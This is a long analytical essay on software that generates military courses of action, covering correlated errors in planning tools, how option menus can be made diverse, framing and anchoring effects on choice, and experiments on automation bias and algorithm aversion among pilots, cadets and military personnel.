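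In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in an experiment called MASH. One program recommended actions against a target, another ranked the forces suited to each action, and a third added supporting forces to make a full plan. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Ohlund's hope that computers will consider every possible effect and give commanders "the highest quality menu of decisions". A captain reported completing five or six tasks in the time one used to take.

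Chaining the programs also compounds their mistakes. If each of the three stages gets 90% of its output right, independently of the others, only 73% of the finished plans are right. An option that the first program drops never reaches the third. The Air Force was still analysing the results in July, when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) described faster decisions but gave no validity rates. It held another DASH that month, with problems that Ohlund, in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, called ambiguous and without a perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they will make it harder for judges to mark a plan simply as valid or invalid.

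### A menu of three when some plans fail

The validity rate for single plans overstates how often every plan on a menu is valid. One vendor's recommendations at DASH-2 were about 70% valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. If each plan's validity is independent of the others', a 70% rate means that three plans are all valid only 34% of the time (0.7³). At a 97% rate, all three are valid 91% of the time (0.97³).

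| Validity of each plan | All three valid | At least two valid | None valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 11% | 47% | 14% |
| 70% | 34% | 78% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 97% | 0.1% |
| 97% | 91% | 99.7% | under 0.01% |

The middle column is the relevant one, because a commander with only one workable plan has no choice to make. At 70%, that column suggests a commander would have at least two workable plans about four times in five. This holds only if the commander can tell which plans are workable.

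The independence assumption is almost certainly wrong for plans from one program, because a single fault can invalidate many of them. One fault accounted for more than 20 percentage points of the DASH-2 vendor's invalid recommendations. Suppose this fault invalidates every plan on two problems out of nine, and each plan on the other seven is independently valid 90% of the time. Overall validity is still 70%. The chance that all three plans are valid rises from 34% to 57%, but the chance that none is valid also rises, from 3% to 22%.

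A set of options that all fail together is also the hardest to catch. The commander compares three plans that all rely on infrared weapons under cloud, sees nothing odd about any of them, and may take their agreement as confirmation that they are sound. Faulty plans may even displace sound ones from the top of the list, because a program that ignores cloud will overrate every weapon that cloud disables. Human staffs have shared faults too, but two officers who disagree about the weather are likely to argue about it in front of the commander.

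### Similar answers from language models

Language models tend to repeat themselves and one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Across a large collection of open-ended questions, they found that a model asked again often gave the same idea in other words, as did models from rival companies.

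Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

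Neither study tested military plans, and developers have since replaced the models involved. Still, a headquarters that buys three planning tools should not assume that their suggestions are independent. The Air Force has not named the companies in the DASH experiments, so outsiders cannot check how many of the tools relied on the same language model.

### Making the plans different on purpose

The simplest remedy is to skip near-copies. The program lists its highest-scoring plan first, then repeatedly adds the best remaining plan that differs by some minimum amount from every plan already listed. In the notional example with four plans, a weight of 0.7 on military effect put A and its near-copy A′ at the top. With a required difference of at least 20 points on some criterion, the menu becomes A, C and B, which restores C, the compromise that no weighting ranks first.

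Including C adds variety, but the program scores it 15.5 points below A. Another method explicitly limits this gap by searching for plans that differ as much as possible from the best one while scoring within a set margin of it. A margin of 10 points allows only A′, a margin of 16 adds C, and a margin of 22 adds B. Commanders could reasonably set the margin themselves, depending on how far they trust the scores.

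A third approach, quality-diversity search, sorts plans into boxes by their features and keeps the best plan in each box. One box might hold night attacks that avoid the river, and another might hold daytime attacks that cross it. As with Nehring and Puppe's measure, the variety of the menu depends on which features the designer chose. With a language model, the wording of the request can also make the options more varied. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked models for several answers and the probability of each, instead of one answer at a time. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

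Software that generates alternatives for battle already exists. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a system that supports a ground commander during combat by systematically searching for better starting configurations. It can run many evaluations in parallel or show results one after another as they arrive. The paper leaves for later research how to group the results so that a commander can make sense of them, and that grouping would determine whether the commander sees different ideas or several versions of the same one.

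Plans that look different can still fail for the same reason. Three attacks from different directions are not much of a choice if they all need fuel from the same depot or data from the same satellite. It would be more useful to require at least one plan that does not depend on the depot, and one that a separate program or a staff officer has checked against different assumptions.

### Plans that a staff would miss

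Supporters of planning software say it broadens the options people consider as well as saving time. At DASH-2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs a sensor he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He valued the tools for generating options "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of".

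His example is convincing up to a point. A program that holds a list of every service's equipment will not omit satellites the way an officer trained on aircraft might. But the scenario had already introduced him to the other services' equipment, and a space officer in the room could have made the same suggestion. The software had also retrieved an existing asset, which is easier than inventing a new way to use one.

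An earlier Army experiment at Fort Leavenworth compared two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels. One team planned by hand, and the other used a set of aids that included a program called CADET. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) reports no evidence that the aids encouraged a "cookbook approach", and suggests that exploring unconventional plans quickly could make officers more inventive. With only one team on each side, the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest effect in either direction, and the gain in inventiveness was a prediction rather than a finding.

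Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on DASH, makes the more careful claim in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026) that AI lets battle managers "consider more options faster". The published DASH figures support "faster". They include the number of machine options and the share that were valid, but not how many of the valid ones the humans had missed. To find out, judges could mix the valid plans from both sides, hide where each came from and group those that share a basic idea. Groups with only machine plans would represent ideas the humans had missed, while a commander relying on the software alone would lose the ideas in groups with only human plans.

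## How framing, order and first suggestions move the choice

Suppose a program has found three workable plans that differ substantially. Two commanders with the same priorities may still choose differently if they see the plans in different orders, or if one reads about survivors and the other about casualties. The confinement premise includes the claim that presentation affects which plan the commander picks. Psychologists distinguish several ways this can happen.

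| Effect | What influences the choice | Example on a COA display |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The wording of the same outcome | "150 casualties" or "450 troops still fit" |
| Anchoring | A number seen beforehand | A risk score above the plan's description |
| Default | What happens if the chooser does nothing | A plan already ticked, which goes out unless the commander changes it |
| Order | An option's place in the list | The plan in the top row |
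| Decoy | An extra option that is clearly worse than one of the others | A near-copy of one plan with higher losses |

### The classic experiments

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Other students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22% of them chose that programme. When the Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with over 6,000 people, the effect was about half as large but still clear.

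Framing affects professionals too. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked doctors, patients and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried a risk of dying in the operation. Of those who read survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read death rates. The framing affected doctors at least as much as patients.

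Part of the framing effect may come from ambiguity, since "200 will be saved" can mean at least 200. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, found that the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly", though later experiments have produced conflicting results. A planning display can guard against both framing and ambiguity by showing casualties and survivors together and stating whether each figure is an average or a minimum.

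Anchoring works even when the number is obviously irrelevant. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The Many Labs project repeated other anchoring experiments and found larger effects than the originals. Birte Englich and colleagues (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 9 gave average sentences of about eight months, compared with about five for those who rolled a 3.

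The figure of merit that accompanied every plan in CSBA's wargames could have acted as an anchor. Unlike a dice roll, it contained some information, so players were right to take it into account. But someone who reads the figure first can no longer say what they would have thought of the plan without it.

The standard example of a default effect is organ donation. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, found that 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out. With no default, 79% agreed. Later studies of defaults usually find an effect, though its size varies a lot. Mitesh Patel and colleagues (2016) describe an American health system whose prescribing software began to select generic drugs unless the doctor opted out. The share of generic prescriptions rose from about 75% to 98%.

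Planning software could likewise leave every plan unticked and require the commander to pick one, which takes one click. A default matters most if the software sends out the top plan when a timer expires, because a commander who lets the time run out may not have judged the plan at all.

Order effects are less predictable. When Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to judge four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, 40% preferred the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Almost nobody thought that position had mattered. On ballot papers, however, the first name usually gains a little. The order of evidence can also matter. In the early 1990s, Leonard Adelman and colleagues gave US Army air-defence personnel the same facts about an aircraft in different sequences, and the sequence affected how hostile they judged it to be.

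The decoy effect is the least robust of the five. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto (1982) showed that when people choose between options A and B, adding a third option that is worse than A in every respect, but not worse than B in every respect, makes more people choose A. Janet Schwartz and Gretchen Chapman (1999) found the effect in doctors choosing between medicines. But in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the effect mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or tried them out, and remained when they read numbers in a table.

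Planning software often presents plans as a table of numbers. In the notional example with four plans, A scored 90 on military effect and 20 on civilian protection, and B scored 30 and 90. A program that showed A, B and a near-copy of A scoring 88 and 18 would accidentally create a decoy, and commanders would probably choose A more often as a result. Removing near-copies from the menu therefore also removes most decoys.

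### Three tools for rerouting an aircraft

A recommendation may draw on all of these effects, but following good advice is sensible. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested whether recommendations also change how people think about the problem. In the study, 30 airline pilots had to reroute aircraft around bad weather. The task resembles choosing a COA because there are many possible routes, the weather may not follow the forecast, and pilots must trade off safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort.

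The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten of them to each of three versions of a planning program:

1. Sketching: the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
2. On request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
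3. Automatic: the program proposed a route as soon as the case opened, and the pilot could still use the other two tools.

Every version gave access to the same weather maps, and every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order.

In the third case, the program recommended a poor route. Scattered summer thunderstorms lay between Cheyenne and San Antonio, with tops as high as 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The program treated the forecast as certain. With its standard limits of no turbulence and no rain, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms in Texas that might have merged. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, it proposed a safer route to the west.

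Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, as did three of those who could ask for a route and one of those who could only sketch one. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier account of the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route, which here means four pilots rather than one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 15% of the time.

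The four did not simply trust the machine. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the sketchers. Several drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, rejected it and returned to the eastern one. They did not appear to consider that the storms beside the eastern route might move or grow, so they held the western route to a stricter test than the suggested one. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route he had turned down.

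Sketching did not guarantee a good plan either. The one sketcher who flew east planned one leg at a time, always choosing the next point that looked furthest from a storm, and never compared the two directions as a whole. He too said later that the west was better.

### How a suggestion changed the reading of the weather

The first case, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, gives stronger statistical evidence and shows the mechanism more clearly. All 30 pilots went north of a line of storms. The program's route turned south again soon after the storms and passed close to them. Nine of the ten pilots in each group that could receive suggestions took that route, but only two of the sketchers did, while six stayed further north. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 experiments.

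Layton and colleagues traced the difference to what each version made the pilots look at. Pilots who sketched their own route had to choose every leg, so they had to zoom in where the route could either turn south or continue north of the storms. There they could see how close the southern leg came to the forecast storms, and they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots given a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, checked fuel and turbulence, and saw no problem. Both groups could open the same maps, but they formed different ideas of how uncertain the weather was.

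Both routes were reasonable in this case, so the suggestion did no harm. Layton and colleagues expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they did not foresee that this would matter here. They object to calling the result overreliance because the label does not explain which design feature caused it or when it will happen again.

The version that gave routes on request produced the same result as the automatic one, although the pilots had looked at the problem and set their own limits before asking. In the mosaic procedure, the commander likewise writes a task order before the software proposes any plans. Setting limits for a plan does not require working through its details, so writing a task order may not give the commander the understanding that the sketchers gained.

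Suggestions clearly helped in the second case, from Oakland to Joliet. The pilots could pass a line of storms to the north, with a tailwind, or to the south, with a headwind. Four sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never looked at the winds. Nineteen of the twenty pilots with access to suggestions went north. In the third case, one sketcher went so far round the storms that he used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required.

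The groups hardly differed in the last case, which had few plausible routes. Seven pilots with the automatic version took the suggested northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups. An early suggestion may therefore matter most when a commander has too many plans to check and so most needs software.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Seeing a suggestion early in their own evaluation affected how people assessed the situation and compared the alternatives. A poor suggestion could strongly influence them to make a poor decision. Designers often rely on the person who makes the final decision to catch mistakes the program was never built to handle. These results imply that people will catch fewer such mistakes if they see the program's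 answer before forming a view of the problem.

Layton and colleagues proposed that the program show the best route in each general direction, so that users would have to look at the data to choose between them. A commander might get a similarly varied set of options from a program that leaves out near-duplicates. But Layton and colleagues warned that people could fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

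### Choosing an airport in an emergency

In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 pilots from German airlines used a flight simulator and chose where to land when something went wrong. Each pilot used one of four versions of an app, with eight pilots per version. The first showed a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. The second used a weighted sum to recommend up to three airports, placed them at the top, and marked possible problems in yellow and red. The third made no recommendations but showed the coloured warnings throughout the flight, including before any emergency. The fourth showed warnings during normal flight and added recommendations once the emergency began.

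In the most revealing scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The app's first recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not take account of traffic, and every other flight bound for Hamburg would be looking for somewhere to land too. Pilots in an earlier focus group had raised this problem without prompting. Zhang and colleagues counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

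| Version of the app | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Warnings throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Warnings, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the table and the recommendations was statistically significant. With groups of eight, its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the flight-planning experiment 30 years earlier. Three pilots in the recommendations group set the app's suggestions aside and thought up their own options. Two of these three were the only pilots in the group who considered the traffic.

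The warnings influenced pilots even without a recommendation. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runways were slightly wet, and the app marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many who saw the red found it hard to ignore, although they judged the runways safe. A COA display that marks a risk in red may have the same effect on a commander who knows the risk is minor.

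Another scenario shows why a high acceptance rate does not prove influence. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the app recommended diverting to Casablanca. Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to resist this recommendation because the focus group had preferred to stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including 15 of the 16 who saw no recommendation, because it was about ten minutes closer. Without the group that saw no recommendation, the app would have appeared to persuade everyone.

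Time pressure also changed how far down the list pilots looked. In the medical emergency, they tended to check only the first airport. When Hamburg closed and there was no rush, nearly all of them came up with their own options, for instance by asking what the airline preferred. Taking the first workable option makes sense when a passenger may die and the list runs from nearest to furthest. It is riskier when the list is ranked by a score whose weights the user has not seen.

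### Sketching a plan before seeing the menu

Some of the pilots suggested that the app should show its recommendation only after they had decided. One compared this to good practice between a captain and a first officer, in which the captain doesn't say which airport they prefer: "Let the other one say it so that there is redundancy". A commander could likewise take a few minutes to sketch a plan before opening the menu. The sketch might show the main attack, the route and the losses the commander would accept.

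Zhang and colleagues review earlier research which found that asking people for an initial decision reduces overreliance. But people dislike it, and the software gives them no help while they think. Deciding first may also make them too resistant to advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. A commander who sketches a plan before seeing the machine's options may therefore reject some good ones along with the bad.

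The flight-planning experiment did not test this sequence, because the sketchers never saw a program's route after drawing their own. The last version of Zhang and colleagues' app came closer to it, since users could study the surrounding airports before any recommendation appeared. Three of them made the Hanover mistake, compared with six in the group given only recommendations. With so few pilots, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six.

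Thinking before a recommendation arrives does not always slow the decision. In the medical emergency, pilots who had used the warnings beforehand and then received a recommendation decided about 82 seconds faster than those who had only the recommendation, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while the others had to check it from scratch.

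But preparation is useful only if the emergency resembles the one people prepared for. In an engine-failure scenario, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to reorient themselves. Before the Hamburg closure, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination. A commander's sketch would go out of date in the same way if the enemy moved.

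The flight-planning experiment allows a rough estimate of when sketching is worthwhile. When the program's route was poor, 40% of pilots with automatic suggestions took it, compared with 10% of those who sketched, so sketching prevented 30 bad choices in 100. When the program's route was good, as in the second case, sketching led 40 pilots in 100 to a slower route. If the program's route were poor one time in ten, sketching would prevent 30 dangerous routes and cause 360 slow ones over 1,000 decisions. It would be worthwhile if a dangerous route were more than 12 times as bad as a slow one, and flying between two growing thunderstorms is surely worse than arriving eight minutes late. Each percentage comes from ten pilots, so the ratio is only an illustration. A commander who saw the menu after sketching should also avoid many of the slow plans, which would make the comparison more favourable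 to sketching.

Some headquarters have more time to sketch a plan than others. A brigade commander planning tomorrow's attack can do it while the software runs. The battle managers in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment had about three minutes for each problem and could not have sketched a plan for every one. They might do so only for decisions that put many lives at risk, or for a random sample of the rest to keep in practice.

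A sketch is also a first suggestion, and the commander may become attached to it. If it reaches staff officers or the software early, they may fill the menu with versions of it, much as some staffs build a briefing around the one plan the commander has asked for. It would be safer for the commander to give them the operation's purpose and limits but keep the sketch private until the menu is ready.

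If a headquarters kept the plans that commanders sketched themselves, it would have evidence it otherwise lacks about whether the program's menu confines their choices. It could count how often commanders dropped their own plan for one on the menu, and other officers could compare the two plans without knowing which came from the program. The menu would be improving decisions if commanders usually switched to better plans, but if they switched just as readily when the program's plan was worse, the way the options were presented would be a likely cause.

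## Automation bias and algorithm aversion among military decision-makers

Automation bias can lead an officer to follow a machine's wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or to miss something the machine failed to flag, which is an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's correct advice. An officer can be prone to both, so training that reduces automation bias will not necessarily affect algorithm aversion.

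Sceptics of machine-generated options usually worry about automation bias, because it would help confine commanders to the options a program offers. Algorithm aversion would weaken the premise that commanders are confined in this way, since an officer who distrusts the program is more likely to order a different plan. The sceptics' argument therefore depends partly on which tendency is more common among soldiers.

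### Students and an unreliable aid

The American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s while studying automated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 students who performed a simple flight task, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

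The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave false instructions about another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six false instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them.

Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more of the ordinary events right, but about 6 fewer of the twelve on which the aid failed. The gain is worth the added errors if all events matter equally, but not if the aid tends to fail on the most dangerous ones.

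The students thought the aid was right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these errors. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member, ordering students to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced the number of false instructions obeyed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it did not reduce the number of missed events. If commanders respond the same way, warning them about automation bias will do more to make them question the plans they see than to make them look for plans the machine left out.

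Airline pilots made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots formally accountable had no significant effect, but that pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Interviewing commanders after an exercise is therefore an unreliable way to find out what they checked.

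### Friendly or hostile aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, and the person could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

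People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. But these rates include changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse. Their evidence on accuracy is more useful, showing that among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

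People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. This is sensible, because people who cannot do a task have more reason to take advice. People also followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested AI, and preferred the AI only when the adviser was still in testing. This result does not fit well with James Johnson's claim that people treat a machine's output as an instrument reading but would debate a colleague's opinion.

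### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To count errors, they used the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check it.

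| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated error rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row shows the same result as the 9.0% and 3.9%, but it comes from a regression that used only the trials with wrong advice. The lower figures are shares of all trials, including the half or so in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Excluding those trials roughly doubles both rates. The regression also adjusted for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

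The figures for right advice are harder to interpret. Doubling them in the same way implies that both groups failed to switch about nine times in ten when the AI was right, which is too often for distrust to be the likely reason. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted the person's first answer. But each person had five easy rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. That makes about 1,560 trials for the public and 524 for the cadets, including those in which the AI agreed with the person. The totals in the table are close to these numbers, so they may include those trials too.

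The totals for algorithm aversion therefore seem to include people whose first answer was right and who kept it after the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The cadets' first answers were probably right more often than the public's, which could hide a greater willingness among cadets to accept correction. The similar rates are thus weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse.

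The result on wrong advice is more reliable. Wrong advice could not mislead people whose first answer was already wrong, and members of the public were probably in that position more often than cadets. Among people who started with the right answer, the gap between cadets and the public may therefore be wider than the regression estimate.

### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets harder to mislead, though they concede they cannot prove it. As evidence, they note that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the matched members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

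The cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. A person who is guessing loses nothing on average by following advice, even random advice, so many members of the public may have been reasonable to follow it. The gap between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for it removes only part of skill's effect.

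It is also doubtful that knowledge of AI was the cause, because background in AI did not predict in the regression who followed wrong advice. If training did help, it may have been general training in decision-making. The cadets may also have paid more attention than members of the public did to an ordinary poll, because their survey came from their own academy and offered a tiny amount of course credit.

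The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap hardly matters because the task does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of recognising aircraft, but the experiment also measured trust in AI, and by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot confidently state something false. The groups also differed in nationality and sex. The cadets attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public. It would be better to survey cadets and other American students of the same age in the same month, or to follow cadets from before their training to after it.

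The cadets faced no consequences for mistakes, whereas an officer in combat faces fatigue, fear and blame, any of which could increase or reduce reliance on the machine. The cadets also had only one task, while staff at a headquarters in battle are more likely to have several at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

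### Simulated strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the imagined stakes much higher. They reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight aerial images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which mark it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its own assessment, which was random, though participants did not know this. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

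When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online experiment with 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. By comparison, people in Horowitz and Kahn's survey changed 23% of their answers overall. The advice in that survey was random and so contradicted about half of their first answers, which means they changed their answers at most about 46% of the time when an adviser disagreed.

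Holbrook's participants had more reason to defer to the robot, because they could not look at the marked image again. They were unsure of their own answers, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing an answer is reasonable for someone who believes that, but they were mistaken to believe it of a robot that had described itself as fallible and had never shown that it was good at the task. When the robot disagreed with them, participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble military targeting procedures.

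*Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting system. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

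This is the largest of these experiments on military personnel, and it counts against the idea that soldiers approve whatever software recommends. Approving fewer strikes is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the rejected strikes should have gone ahead, and extra caution about software that proposes killing many civilians may be good judgment. An officer who rejects a strike can also do nothing, at least for a while, whereas a commander who distrusts all three plans for tomorrow's defence still has to choose some way to defend.

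### What officers say about trusting AI

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment to survey officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. A conjoint experiment varies several features of an imaginary system at once to find out which ones affect people's answers. The officers' trust in AI for strategic deliberations depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that US service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy.

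*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, found similar doubts. Participants with a robot adviser often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following the robot blindly.

These answers suggest that officers do not begin with uncritical faith in AI, but they are poor evidence of what officers would do with an actual recommendation. An officer may be as unaware of a program's influence as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were of how an item's position affected their choices. Skitka's students also had a low opinion of their aid, yet they obeyed most of its false instructions.

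### Planning missile strikes against the clock

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes an experiment from Mary Cummings's laboratory at MIT. Sixteen participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions, a task closer to composing a plan than recognising an aircraft or approving a strike. They could match them by hand or ask an algorithm for a complete solution, which broke no firm rules but was usually not the best available. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left.

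Participants' odds of calling on the algorithm doubled in the scenario with time pressure, but their overall scores did not change significantly. The software may have made up for the lost time, or the pressure may have been too mild to affect scores. Asking for help with 90 seconds left is sensible, so the increase was not simply a result of bias.

Some participants refused to use the algorithm because they did not know how it worked and had heard that its solutions were imperfect. Boussemart and colleagues thought that the new orders disrupted these participants most. An experienced Air Force officer, by contrast, accepted the algorithm's solutions as good enough. The participant who scored best under pressure took the algorithm's plan and reassigned two missiles. With so few participants, these are only anecdotes, but they show that a planner can rely on a program for a draft and still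 improve it.

### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Talbert's example of automation bias comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures. The chain began with an error in the automated aid and continued because crews normally left the system on its automated settings.

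The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications with other units were poor, and they had too little training in recognising false alarms. They acted on a wrong classification, so this was an error of commission, but they had little to check the classification against. The inquiry's account therefore gives less support to Talbert's claim that human observations contradicted the machine.

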